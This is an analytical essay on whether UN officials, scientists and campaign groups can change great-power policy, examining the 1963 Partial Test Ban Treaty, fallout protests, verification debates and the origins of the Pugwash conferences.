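# Can Weak International Officials Move Great Powers by Appealing to Scientists and Publics?

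## Who are the weak actors, and what counts as moving a great power?

Since the start of the nuclear age, international officials, scientists and campaign groups have tried to change what the most powerful states do with dangerous technologies. They have asked governments to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, give up chemicals that thin the ozone layer, cut greenhouse gas emissions, ban landmines and, in the last few years, restrain artificial intelligence. They could not force governments to comply. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much such appeals achieve, partly because it is easy to confuse whether a state changed its policy with whether it would have done so anyway.

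A great power here means a state that others cannot force to act on a major security matter. Since 1945 the great powers have mainly been the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China. A weak actor is a person or body that cannot coerce or pay such a state. Weak actors may be famous and well connected, and some hold high office.

### Officials, scientists and campaigners

Of these officials, the UN Secretary-General has the most prestigious office. Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. Article 99 adds the political power to bring to the Security Council any matter "which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security, without any state's request or agreement. Rule 3 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure then requires the Council's president to call a meeting. The Secretary-General's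 legal power goes no further. The Council need not decide anything, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a decision. Secretaries-General have often relied on the prestige of the office instead, as U Thant did when he wrote to both superpowers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Other officials run specialised agencies or treaty secretariats. A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation or treaty. These officials have no vote either, but they draft documents, advise the people who chair negotiations, and usually know the history of a subject better than the diplomats who work on it temporarily.

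The states that an official might want to move also choose the official. Governments nominate candidates for Secretary-General, the Security Council recommends one, and the General Assembly appoints, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. A recommendation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), which covered the contest to succeed António Guterres. In that poll, on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Four days later, with Guterres due to leave at the end of the month, the Council still had not agreed on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). A Secretary-General serves for five years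 and can serve a second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, so one who hopes to stay on has a reason not to offend any of the five permanent members.

The UN also depends on great powers for money. The United States must pay 22% of its regular budget and China 20%. By 30 September 2026 unpaid American dues had reached $4.26 billion, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). That is more than the regular budget for the year ($3.45 billion), though most of the debt is for peacekeeping. The 2026 budget was 15% smaller than the one before and came with a 19% cut in staffing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). In April the US administration reportedly told other members that it would pay a significant part of what it owed if the Secretary-General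 made certain reforms. Article 100 of the Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them in their duties, but it does not stop a government from paying late.

Scientists bring knowledge that governments need and, often, personal access to decision-makers. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, treated control over knowledge as a kind of power in its own right. That power is fragile because governments, Haas noted, have tended to settle matters on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps.

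Campaign groups have members and are good at publicity. They can show an elected politician that voters care, which an official in Geneva cannot do. But they seldom see classified information, and they can do little where a government forbids them to organise. This last limit is important because two of the three great powers have been one-party states for much of the period.

### Four routes to a decision

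In Haas's account, experts can persuade governments when leaders face a technical problem and are uncertain which policy would serve them, often after a shock such as a disaster or an alarming scientific finding. Leaders then turn to specialists. Sometimes those specialists form what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Their advice is therefore consistent. They explain what does the harm and what would reduce it, and leaders use that explanation to work out where their state's interest lies. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and secretariats, where their view becomes routine and may outlast the initial alarm. Leaders in one country can then influence how leaders elsewhere see their own interests.

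Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control, political leaders selected it from among its competitors, and it then spread to other countries. Adler also found that the American expert community consisted of several factions with some common ground against shared rivals, so a network apparently does not have to agree on everything to be effective.

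*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes a form of public pressure it calls the boomerang. A group whose own government will not listen sends information to allies abroad, who lobby their own governments and international organisations to press the first government from outside. This has little force against a great power, because no outside government can compel it to change course on a major security matter. That leaves the middle step, in which citizens press a government they can vote out. A foreign scientist's measurements or a UN official's speech can still help their campaign. If that is right, this route should work better on the United States than on Russia or China.

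Small states can also try to change what counts as decent behaviour. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle for norms, meaning shared standards of proper conduct. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the standard. Once roughly a third of the world's states have done so, including some without which the norm would be pointless, the process tends to tip, and more states join to look respectable, even without pressure at home. Eventually officials follow the standard without thinking about it. For nuclear weapons, the indispensable states are the great powers, so a hundred small countries could sign a ban without removing a single warhead. Supporters of such bans reply with a claim that can be tested, which is that a norm may bind in practice a government that never accepted it in law, because breaking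 it becomes embarrassing.

Secretariats often work through others, which Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl called orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An international body finds intermediaries who already share its aim, such as scientists, cities, firms or campaign groups, and gives them information, recognition, a platform or some money to help them press governments. The climate secretariat has worked this way with cities and companies. The intermediaries take part voluntarily, so the secretariat cannot command them any more than it can command states.

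In *Managers of Global Change* (2009), Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner distinguished environmental secretariats' cognitive influence (on what governments know and believe), normative influence (on negotiations and rules) and executive influence (through practical help in carrying out policy). Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024), in *Environmental Treaty Secretariats as Attention-Seeking Bureaucracies*, add that negotiators usually lack attention rather than information, so a secretariat has to get itself noticed. It can feed material to the person chairing the talks or build support outside the talks so that others press the negotiators.

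There is evidence that this sometimes works, even against the wishes of rich states. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024), in the *Introduction* to a volume on environmental secretariats, cite research on the desertification treaty, whose secretariat was pivotal in creating a permanent review committee that most donor countries did not want. They also cite work on the biodiversity secretariat, which drafts decisions for governments to adopt. Its technical drafts often passed with minor changes, but negotiators usually amended or rewrote its drafts on highly contested subjects. A review committee matters far less to states than a missile force does, and the biodiversity drafts suggest that officials have the most influence on subjects governments care least about.

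### The realist objection

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power and security interests of states, argue that weak actors succeed by any of the four routes only when a great power already wants the result. In their view, the great power's leaders praise the scientists whose advice suits them and ignore the others, and campaigners then take credit for a decision made on military or economic grounds.

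Some contributors to the 1992 special issue assumed that leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing goals. John Ikenberry's case study of economists who helped plan the postwar economy found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas concluded that how far experts get their way depends strongly on the distribution of power among states. The same article cites earlier studies of American science policy and regulation that found, at best, "slight and transitory" influence by scientists.

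Still, the objection assumes that leaders know what they want before anyone advises them, and on a new technical problem they may not. If a government has no settled view on whether a chemical or a weapon threatens its own population, the people who explain the danger are helping to form the interest that a realist would later cite as the cause. Governments are also rarely united. A ministry that favours restraint may lose the argument until outside experts give it figures, and in that case "the great power already wanted it" is true of only part of the government.

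The objection also becomes impossible to refute if people treat every concession as proof that the leaders already wanted to make it. Testing it requires evidence of what the leaders wanted before the appeal reached them.

### Words, talks, commitments and conduct

A great power can move in four ways. Its words change when its leaders or diplomats take a new public position, for example by admitting a danger they had denied or voting for a non-binding UN resolution. Its talks change when it agrees to negotiate something it had refused to discuss, or gives its negotiators authority to settle. Its commitments change when it accepts an obligation that others can hold it to, in a treaty, a law or a formal pledge. Its conduct changes when its armed forces, laboratories or firms change what they do. Keck and Sikkink ranked the effects of campaigns in a similar way, from getting a subject discussed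 to changing state behaviour.

These do not always come in order. A state may stop testing a weapon without signing anything, or sign a treaty and cheat, which is why verification (the means by which states check on one another) matters so much in arms control. Leaders sometimes change what they say to avoid changing anything else. Governments can also abandon commitments. In January 2026, as Legis1 reported, President Trump instructed US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention. Conduct matters most because it is what worried the people making the appeals, but a change in conduct that rests on one leader's preference may end when that leader leaves office.

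### How to tell whether an appeal made the difference

In *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?*, Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2021) define a secretariat's influence counterfactually, as the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. They set four conditions for crediting a secretariat with influence: its officials had a preference of their own, they worked for it, the final decision matches it, and the decision can be traced to their work. A match alone proves little, because somebody has usually called for whatever a government ends up doing.

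Historians and political scientists look for the link by tracing a decision step by step. They check timing first because it is easy to check and can rule out a claim. If the leaders had made up their minds before a petition arrived, the petition did not persuade them. The best evidence comes from archives, especially minutes and memoranda by people who did not expect the public to read them. Presidents may cite public opinion in a speech to flatter the public, but if they worry about it in a closed meeting, they probably mean it. Participants can fill in what nobody wrote down, though they forget things and have reputations to protect.

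The investigator also has to consider rival explanations, such as that the technology had become obsolete, a cheaper substitute had appeared, or the other side had made a concession. Comparison helps test these explanations. Haas and the other contributors to the special issue compared policymakers in one country over time, and countries that had an active expert community with countries that didn't. With three great powers and a few dozen decisions, such comparisons never settle a case the way an experiment would. The appeal's effect is also often a matter of degree, since without it the same decision might have come two years later or in a weaker form.

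The published record is biased towards optimism, partly because researchers tend to study famous successes. Few people write the history of a petition that a ministry ignored. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticizes most research on expert networks for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Ege and colleagues say they chose their two cases, from the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, because influence was especially likely there. Those cases suit their aim of studying how officials seek influence, but they cannot show how often officials succeed.

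The other bias is credit-claiming. One WHO official told Ege and colleagues that the organisation's plan for non-communicable diseases rested on a vision that "did not exist in any country really". The official may well be right, and a separate study partly supports the account, but staff are hardly neutral judges of their own importance. Studies can also underestimate officials' influence, because governments dislike admitting that they gave way. Secretariats often hide their preferences or attribute them to others, as Jörgens and colleagues point out, so some of their influence may leave no trace.

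An invented case shows how the test works. A great power's air force releases clouds of metal dust at high altitude to blind enemy radar. In March a network of astronomers publishes measurements showing that the dust will stay up for decades. In May the head of a UN agency calls for a halt, and by the end of July two million people in the country have signed a petition. In September the president tells reporters that the releases are over, and they stop.

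The great power has changed both what it says and what it does, though there were no talks and the president signed nothing. Because of the timing, people credit the campaigners for twenty years, until the archives open. Minutes from January, two months before the astronomers published, show the air force asking to end the programme because the dust was blinding its own radar as well, though only after one last series of releases the following April. Those minutes alone would support a realist explanation, but the same files hold a memorandum from August in which an adviser weighs the April series against the astronomers' figures and the petition. The president has written "cancel it" in the margin. This suggests that the campaign helped stop the last series, although the air force already planned to end the programme. The petition's organiser was therefore wrong to claim in a memoir to have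 ended the programme, and the president's memoir is wrong to leave the petition out. Another great power, with the same radar trouble and no campaign at home, carried out its own last series before stopping, which is consistent with this explanation.

So the programme would have ended anyway. The astronomers and petitioners together prevented one series of releases, but the next president was free to start again. The files don't mention the head of the UN agency. The speech in May may have brought in some of the two million signatures, but nobody can show that it did.

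## Did the campaign against fallout produce the 1963 test ban?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permits them underground. It was the first formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War, and it followed nine years of protest by scientists, campaign groups and non-aligned governments. All three signatories then stopped testing in the atmosphere. Historians argue about how much of this change the protesters caused.

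### From Castle Bravo to the petitions

Much of the alarm about fallout began with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded in the Pacific on 28 February 1954 (1 March local time). The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons but got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. In May, US military analysts concluded that such a bomb could make some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

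That April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had asked the nuclear powers for a standstill on testing, even if they could agree on nothing else. They kept testing, and Western governments kept treating a test ban as one step in a general disarmament deal, as Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Washington stopped insisting on the wider deal only in early 1959. The test ban was eventually separated from general disarmament, as Nehru had wanted, though it is hard to show that he was the reason.

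The UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, in December 1955. The United States supported it, partly because it preferred a committee that collected data to a debate about stopping tests. UNSCEAR's first report, in August 1958, warned that even small doses might cause genetic harm, but its members voted down a Soviet proposal to call for an end to testing. A second report followed in 1962. UNSCEAR gave governments a common set of measurements, which was useful when each side suspected the other's figures. I can't make a stronger claim about its influence, because the American documents from August 1958 that Burr and Montford describe are about detection, weapons and the country's reputation.

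Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was more direct. In 1957 he predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and 200,000 serious birth defects, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. In January 1958 Pauling gave UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the case for testing, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

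Both could be right, because a very small risk to each person adds up to many deaths across the world's population. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) found that by 1962 the two camps differed little in their scientific analysis of fallout and mainly disagreed about its moral importance. A tentative American government study in 2001 estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

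The best-known American campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement written by Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and signed by 48 prominent people. In 1956, according to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins had helped persuade Adlai Stevenson to campaign for a halt to tests during his unsuccessful run for president as the Democratic candidate.

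### The teeth of St Louis

Strontium-90 is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about 29 years. It resembles calcium chemically, so the body stores it in bones and teeth, where its radiation can cause cancer. After a nuclear test it settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and children and pregnant women drink the milk. The crown of a milk tooth forms before birth and during the first year or so of life. After that, the crown exchanges little mineral with the rest of the body, so a tooth that falls out at six or seven preserves a record of the strontium-90 in the diet years earlier.

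In December 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis, working with the city's two universities, began to collect baby teeth. The physicians Louise and Eric Reiss and the biologist Barry Commoner were among the founders. Parents sent in each tooth with details of the child's birth, early diet and the mother's home during pregnancy. Laboratory staff sorted the teeth by year of birth and measured the strontium-90 in batches, since a single tooth held very little. The Baby Tooth Survey ran for twelve years and gathered some 300,000 teeth. Children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

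Popular accounts credit the survey with helping to persuade President Kennedy to sign the treaty. The fifty-fold figure can't have persuaded him, because a child born in 1963 was still growing those teeth when he signed and would not lose them until about 1969. The survey's first results, from November 1961, covered children born in the early 1950s and showed a smaller rise. By then the survey had given thousands of families a reason to think of weapons tests as affecting their own children, which probably helped the campaign more than the results did.

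### How Washington treated its critics

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested American bombs, denied that fallout was harming anyone and attacked those who disagreed. But Burr and Montford note that the AEC's internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. President Eisenhower said in 1957 that the scientists' protest looked almost like an organised affair.

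The State Department had refused Pauling a passport in 1952 and relented in 1954, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned him twice and demanded the names of those who had collected signatures for the petition. He refused, and the senators did not pursue a contempt charge. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who presided, also investigated SANE for communists. Cousins responded by barring communists from membership, which divided the group and drove supporters away.

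According to the publisher's description of Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb*, officials tried to repress protest, then contain it, and finally accommodate it. Senator Dodd's career fits this pattern rather well. Less than three years after questioning Pauling, he proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. Pauling was awarded the 1962 Nobel Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty came into force.

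### The moratorium of 1958 and its collapse

There is good evidence that world opinion worried American leaders in private. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1954, two months after Bravo, Eisenhower complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." In April 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked advisers whether better weapons were worth having "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States". Dulles was afraid of losing Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. Foreign publics could elect governments that would cause trouble in the alliance, which gives outside pressure somewhat more influence over a great power than one might expect.

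Still, worry alone had produced nothing for four years. Eisenhower was interested in a halt from the start but reluctant to overrule the AEC, whose chairman, Lewis Strauss, firmly opposed it. *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* goes further, concluding that the president strongly wanted an agreement and met constant resistance from Strauss and Teller. If so, the realists' claim that the great power already wanted the result holds for its president but not for much of its government.

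After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower brought a new group of science advisers into the White House. In the spring of 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that inspectors could police a ban and that a halt would preserve the American lead in weapons. On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, having just finished a large series. That summer, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva and agreed on how to detect violations.

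On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. When Strauss protested in private, Eisenhower replied that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three nuclear powers hurried through a last round of tests before negotiations opened on 31 October, and then stopped.

The campaign seems to have contributed to this, but indirectly. Protest made testing diplomatically damaging, and Soviet propaganda made it more so. The science advisers, few of whom were protesters, gave Eisenhower a military argument to answer Strauss and Teller. I doubt that the moratorium would have come in 1958 without both the diplomatic pressure and the advisers' argument.

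The pause in testing lasted almost three years. In September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing with about fifty explosions in three months, including one of 58 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, but Kennedy hesitated until March 1962 before deciding to resume atmospheric tests. Jacobson and Stein describe a bitter argument in which Kennedy's science adviser, the State Department and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, opposed atmospheric tests, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, supported them. Kennedy worried about fallout and doubted the military case, but he feared that a second Soviet series, with no American tests in between, might give Moscow an important advantage.

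Kennedy did order the military to keep fallout to a minimum and to conduct whatever tests it could underground. That was about as much as public concern could achieve once the Soviet Union had begun testing. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962, when the protest movement was larger and better organised than it had been in 1958.

### Why verification decided the treaty's scope

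To police a test ban, a government has to distinguish explosions from natural events. This is fairly easy for tests in the air. Meteors and lightning can produce pressure waves and radio pulses like those of an explosion, but nothing in nature produces anything like fresh radioactive debris. The fallout that frightened the public was therefore also the best evidence of a violation. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the Geneva meeting, aircraft could collect the debris two to five days after a test. Because the wind also carries it across borders, a government can gather the evidence without entering the country that held the test.

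A deeply buried explosion traps its debris, so it can be detected at a distance only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. In 1958 seismologists had one accepted way to tell the two apart, which was to check whether the first movement on the seismograph was up or down. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should move up first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing some places and pulling others, so the ground at some stations first moves down.

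This test needs a clear reading from several stations, but the first movement from a small explosion cannot be distinguished from the earth's background vibration. The West also could not rely on Soviet-run stations, because switching a few wires would make an upward movement look like a downward one.

The Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, had to design a worldwide monitoring system around these problems. Its members had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. The Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of underground explosions as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, and both sides accepted his proposal.

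Penney's system would have had a good chance of detecting one-kiloton tests in the air. It could also identify about 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five-kiloton underground explosions, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that inspectors might have to visit. The experts' report was vague about who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection. James Fisk, who led the Western panel, tried to find out whether Washington considered the system's blind spots an acceptable risk, but he could not get an answer. As a result, the scientists in effect chose a negotiating position for their governments.

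The agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new Nevada tests had shown detection to be much harder than the experts had thought. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the real figure was about zero. The Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

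Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a second difficulty. He calculated that a state could weaken the seismic signal from a test by a factor of up to 300 by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. An American review panel estimated that the likely factor was about ten. The Soviet delegates were outraged that the United States was working out how to break a treaty it said it wanted.

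The negotiators then haggled over how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet soil. The Americans came down from 20 to seven, and Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet Union offered two or three, withdrew the offer, and made it again in late 1962. At the Pugwash conferences, scientists from both sides had proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to get round the problem. Khrushchev wrote later that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Better seismographs might therefore not have been enough for Moscow, although they would have weakened the American case for inspections. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismology could do what Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

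A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, argued for such a ban in January 1959 as a way to go on testing. Dulles rejected the idea because the public would blame the United States for abandoning a full ban. But by April Eisenhower was offering Khrushchev a version of it, and the West made similar offers in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused them all. The treaty is therefore hard to credit entirely to the pressure of Western opinion on Western governments, since those governments had been offering much the same bargain for four years.

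### Norman Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

Cousins entered the diplomacy when Pope John XXIII, who wanted better relations with Moscow, asked him to see Khrushchev. Cousins first visited Kennedy in November 1962 and offered to carry a message. Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to know that the administration was serious about peace and a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter with proposals for a ban.

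The two governments then disagreed over inspections. Khrushchev believed the Americans had hinted they would accept two to four a year, and he had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. He felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. After six hours, Khrushchev accepted it had been "an honest misunderstanding" but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins returned to Washington and urged Kennedy to offer the Soviet people a new relationship in a speech, and later supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June.

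Wittner calls that speech the catalyst for the treaty. Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, credits Cousins with making the thaw between the two leaders possible. Pietrobon (2025), in *Peacemaker in the Cold War*, counts Cousins among the pioneers of Track II diplomacy, which is unofficial contact between well-connected private people from rival states.

Jacobson and Stein give Cousins a smaller part. In their account, Kennedy had decided earlier that spring to make a speech about peace, and Cousins contributed to its timing. The dates support some of their caution, because Khrushchev seems to have been moving toward an agreement before Kennedy spoke. On 24 April, after the second visit, the American and British ambassadors brought Khrushchev a joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan, written largely at British urging, and got an unpromising reply. After more letters, Khrushchev agreed on 8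 June to hold talks in Moscow, two days before Kennedy announced them in his speech. On the day of the speech, Harold Wilson, the leader of the British Labour Party, who had just spent three hours with Khrushchev, told reporters in Moscow that the prospects for a partial ban were fairly good.

The speech improved matters. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the negotiators finished their work within seven weeks. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own, so Cousins probably deserves credit for its conciliatory tone. But Cousins could see both leaders because Kennedy wanted a messenger. Although he was co-chairman of SANE, he was doing a job Kennedy had given him, so I would not count his journeys as outside pressure on Kennedy.

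### Winning the Senate

The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 senators for the comprehensive ban that Kennedy was still seeking, ten too few. On 27 May Dodd introduced a resolution, with 33 co-sponsors, supporting a ban on only those tests that contaminated the air and the oceans. Kennedy feared that the resolution would undercut the comprehensive ban, and it may well have shown Moscow which treaty the Senate would pass.

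The Joint Chiefs mattered at least as much. They had concluded that the comprehensive draft was "not consistent with the national security", and their opposition would have doomed any treaty. They accepted the partial treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. Kennedy formed a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to build public support. Cousins planned much of its work and debated Teller on television. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

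American opinion on testing shifted before the treaty. In 1957 Gallup found that roughly six in ten Americans would stop hydrogen bomb tests if every other country did. In the summer of 1961, while the moratorium still held, Americans favoured resuming tests by about two to one. By September 1963 a Harris poll put approval of the treaty at around four in five. Public demand for a ban had evidently not been steady since Bravo. Americans liked a ban that bound the Soviet Union, and they liked it better once a treaty had been signed and Kennedy had campaigned for it. Years of publicity about fallout in milk and children's teeth must have helped, but the polls can't separate the campaigners' influence from Kennedy's.

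### The movement and its rivals

Wittner has made the fullest case for the movement's influence. According to the Wilson Center, which hosted a talk on this research, Wittner credits public pressure with both the 1958 moratorium and Kennedy's signing of the 1963 treaty, and argues that public opinion ruled out some policies and forced leaders to adopt others. The private remarks of Eisenhower and Dulles are the strongest evidence for this.

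Sceptics can point to several other well-documented motives. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and renewed their interest in an agreement. Kennedy also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and warned in March 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. China worried him most. American officials hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China or at least isolate it, and Kennedy had the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond. But he was quarrelling with Mao, and Harriman believed he wanted to use the treaty to embarrass China. The Soviet government also feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons.

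These motives explain the timing better than the movement does. Fallout had been a public issue since 1954, whereas the missile crisis and the worst of the Sino-Soviet quarrel came just before Khrushchev changed course. The Soviet Union had also completed two years of heavy testing. According to Wittner, scientists in the Soviet bloc did press for an end to the arms race. But Khrushchev did not have to answer to voters or to a campaign free of state control, and he had already defied world opinion in 1961.

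They don't explain the treaty's form as well. A government worried mainly about proliferation would want to ban underground tests too, because a new nuclear state could develop a bomb that way. Some of Kennedy's advisers said so and thought the partial ban merely "worth a try". The treaty did reliably end most fallout, the one thing the public had complained about from the beginning. But concerns about verification would have pushed the negotiators towards the same text, so its wording proves little by itself.

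I find another link more persuasive. The Joint Chiefs could accept the treaty because the laboratories had learned to test underground, partly in response to concern about fallout. Gerald Johnson, who ran tests for the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled that rising concern about fallout stimulated the technique in the late 1950s. In 1956 the testers had waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep fallout near the site to an acceptable level. Some of that concern would have existed without any petition, since nobody wanted to contaminate Nevada. But the military's acceptance of underground testing was partly a result of public concern, so it is not a fully separate explanation for the treaty.

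I think that without the campaign the three powers would have kept testing in the atmosphere for some years longer, perhaps until cleaner methods became cheaper or another crisis brought them together. Even with the campaign, Khrushchev would probably have refused a partial ban again if not for the events of 1962 and 1963.

### What the treaty left alone

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three states that signed it in Moscow. They had held 231 such tests between 1953 and 1958 alone. France and China refused to join and together exploded more than 70 bombs in the atmosphere after 1963. China held the last of these tests in 1980. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (National Security Archive, 2013) reports that underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas, some of which crossed borders. Even so, children swallowed far less strontium-90 than they would have if the superpowers had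 kept testing as they did in 1962.

The arms race continued after the treaty. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about 50 a year, as Richards and Zavales calculate. The three original nuclear powers had averaged 38 atmospheric tests a year in 1953–58. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' development of new weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit their arms race but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

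Wittner, who gives the campaigners more credit than most, concedes that their success weakened them. SANE had described a halt to testing as a first step toward addressing armaments more broadly. Once the fallout stopped, much of the public lost interest in the tests, and the great powers did not sign a treaty banning underground explosions until 1996. The US Senate rejected it three years later.

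## What did the Pugwash conferences change?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons and other threats to peace. They began in July 1957, a few months before SANE's first advertisement, and the organisers hoped to persuade governments directly instead of through voters. Supporters credit the conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The evidence that they contributed is much stronger for the 1972 treaty than for the test ban.

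### Niels Bohr's failed appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the wartime bomb project, tried private persuasion before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own weapon soon after the war. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin that the project existed, without technical details, and to propose international control before the bomb was ready, because a later offer would look like a threat.

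Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. In August Roosevelt received Bohr warmly and seemed to agree with him. A month later Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that rejected Bohr's idea and called for inquiries to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill also wrote that Bohr was on the verge of a "mortal" crime. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was still repeating the remark fifty years later, in the interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994).

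Bohr then turned to the public with an open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, in which he argued for an "open world" where people and knowledge could cross borders freely. The Korean War began sixteen days later, and no great power took up the proposal.

Few scientists have had better access to political leaders than Bohr had in 1944, but he did not change even what those leaders said. He was asking Britain and the United States to confide in the Soviet Union, which Churchill distrusted, and no Soviet colleague was making the same case to Stalin.

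### From the manifesto to the first meeting

Rotblat (2001) recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact under Stalin. That began to change after Stalin died in March 1953, and a year later the Castle Bravo test gave scientists an urgent reason to talk. Rotblat, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998) that he first met the philosopher Bertrand Russell in April 1954, in a BBC television programme about the hydrogen bomb.

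In July 1955 Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed a week before his death. It warned that hydrogen bombs put the future of the human race in doubt and urged scientists from both sides to meet. Nearly all of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, but only one, Leopold Infeld of Poland, lived in a communist country. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how carefully Russell guarded the project's neutrality. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had helped him draft the manifesto, but Russell insisted that the conference have no link with the communist-led federation of scientists that Joliot-Curie headed.

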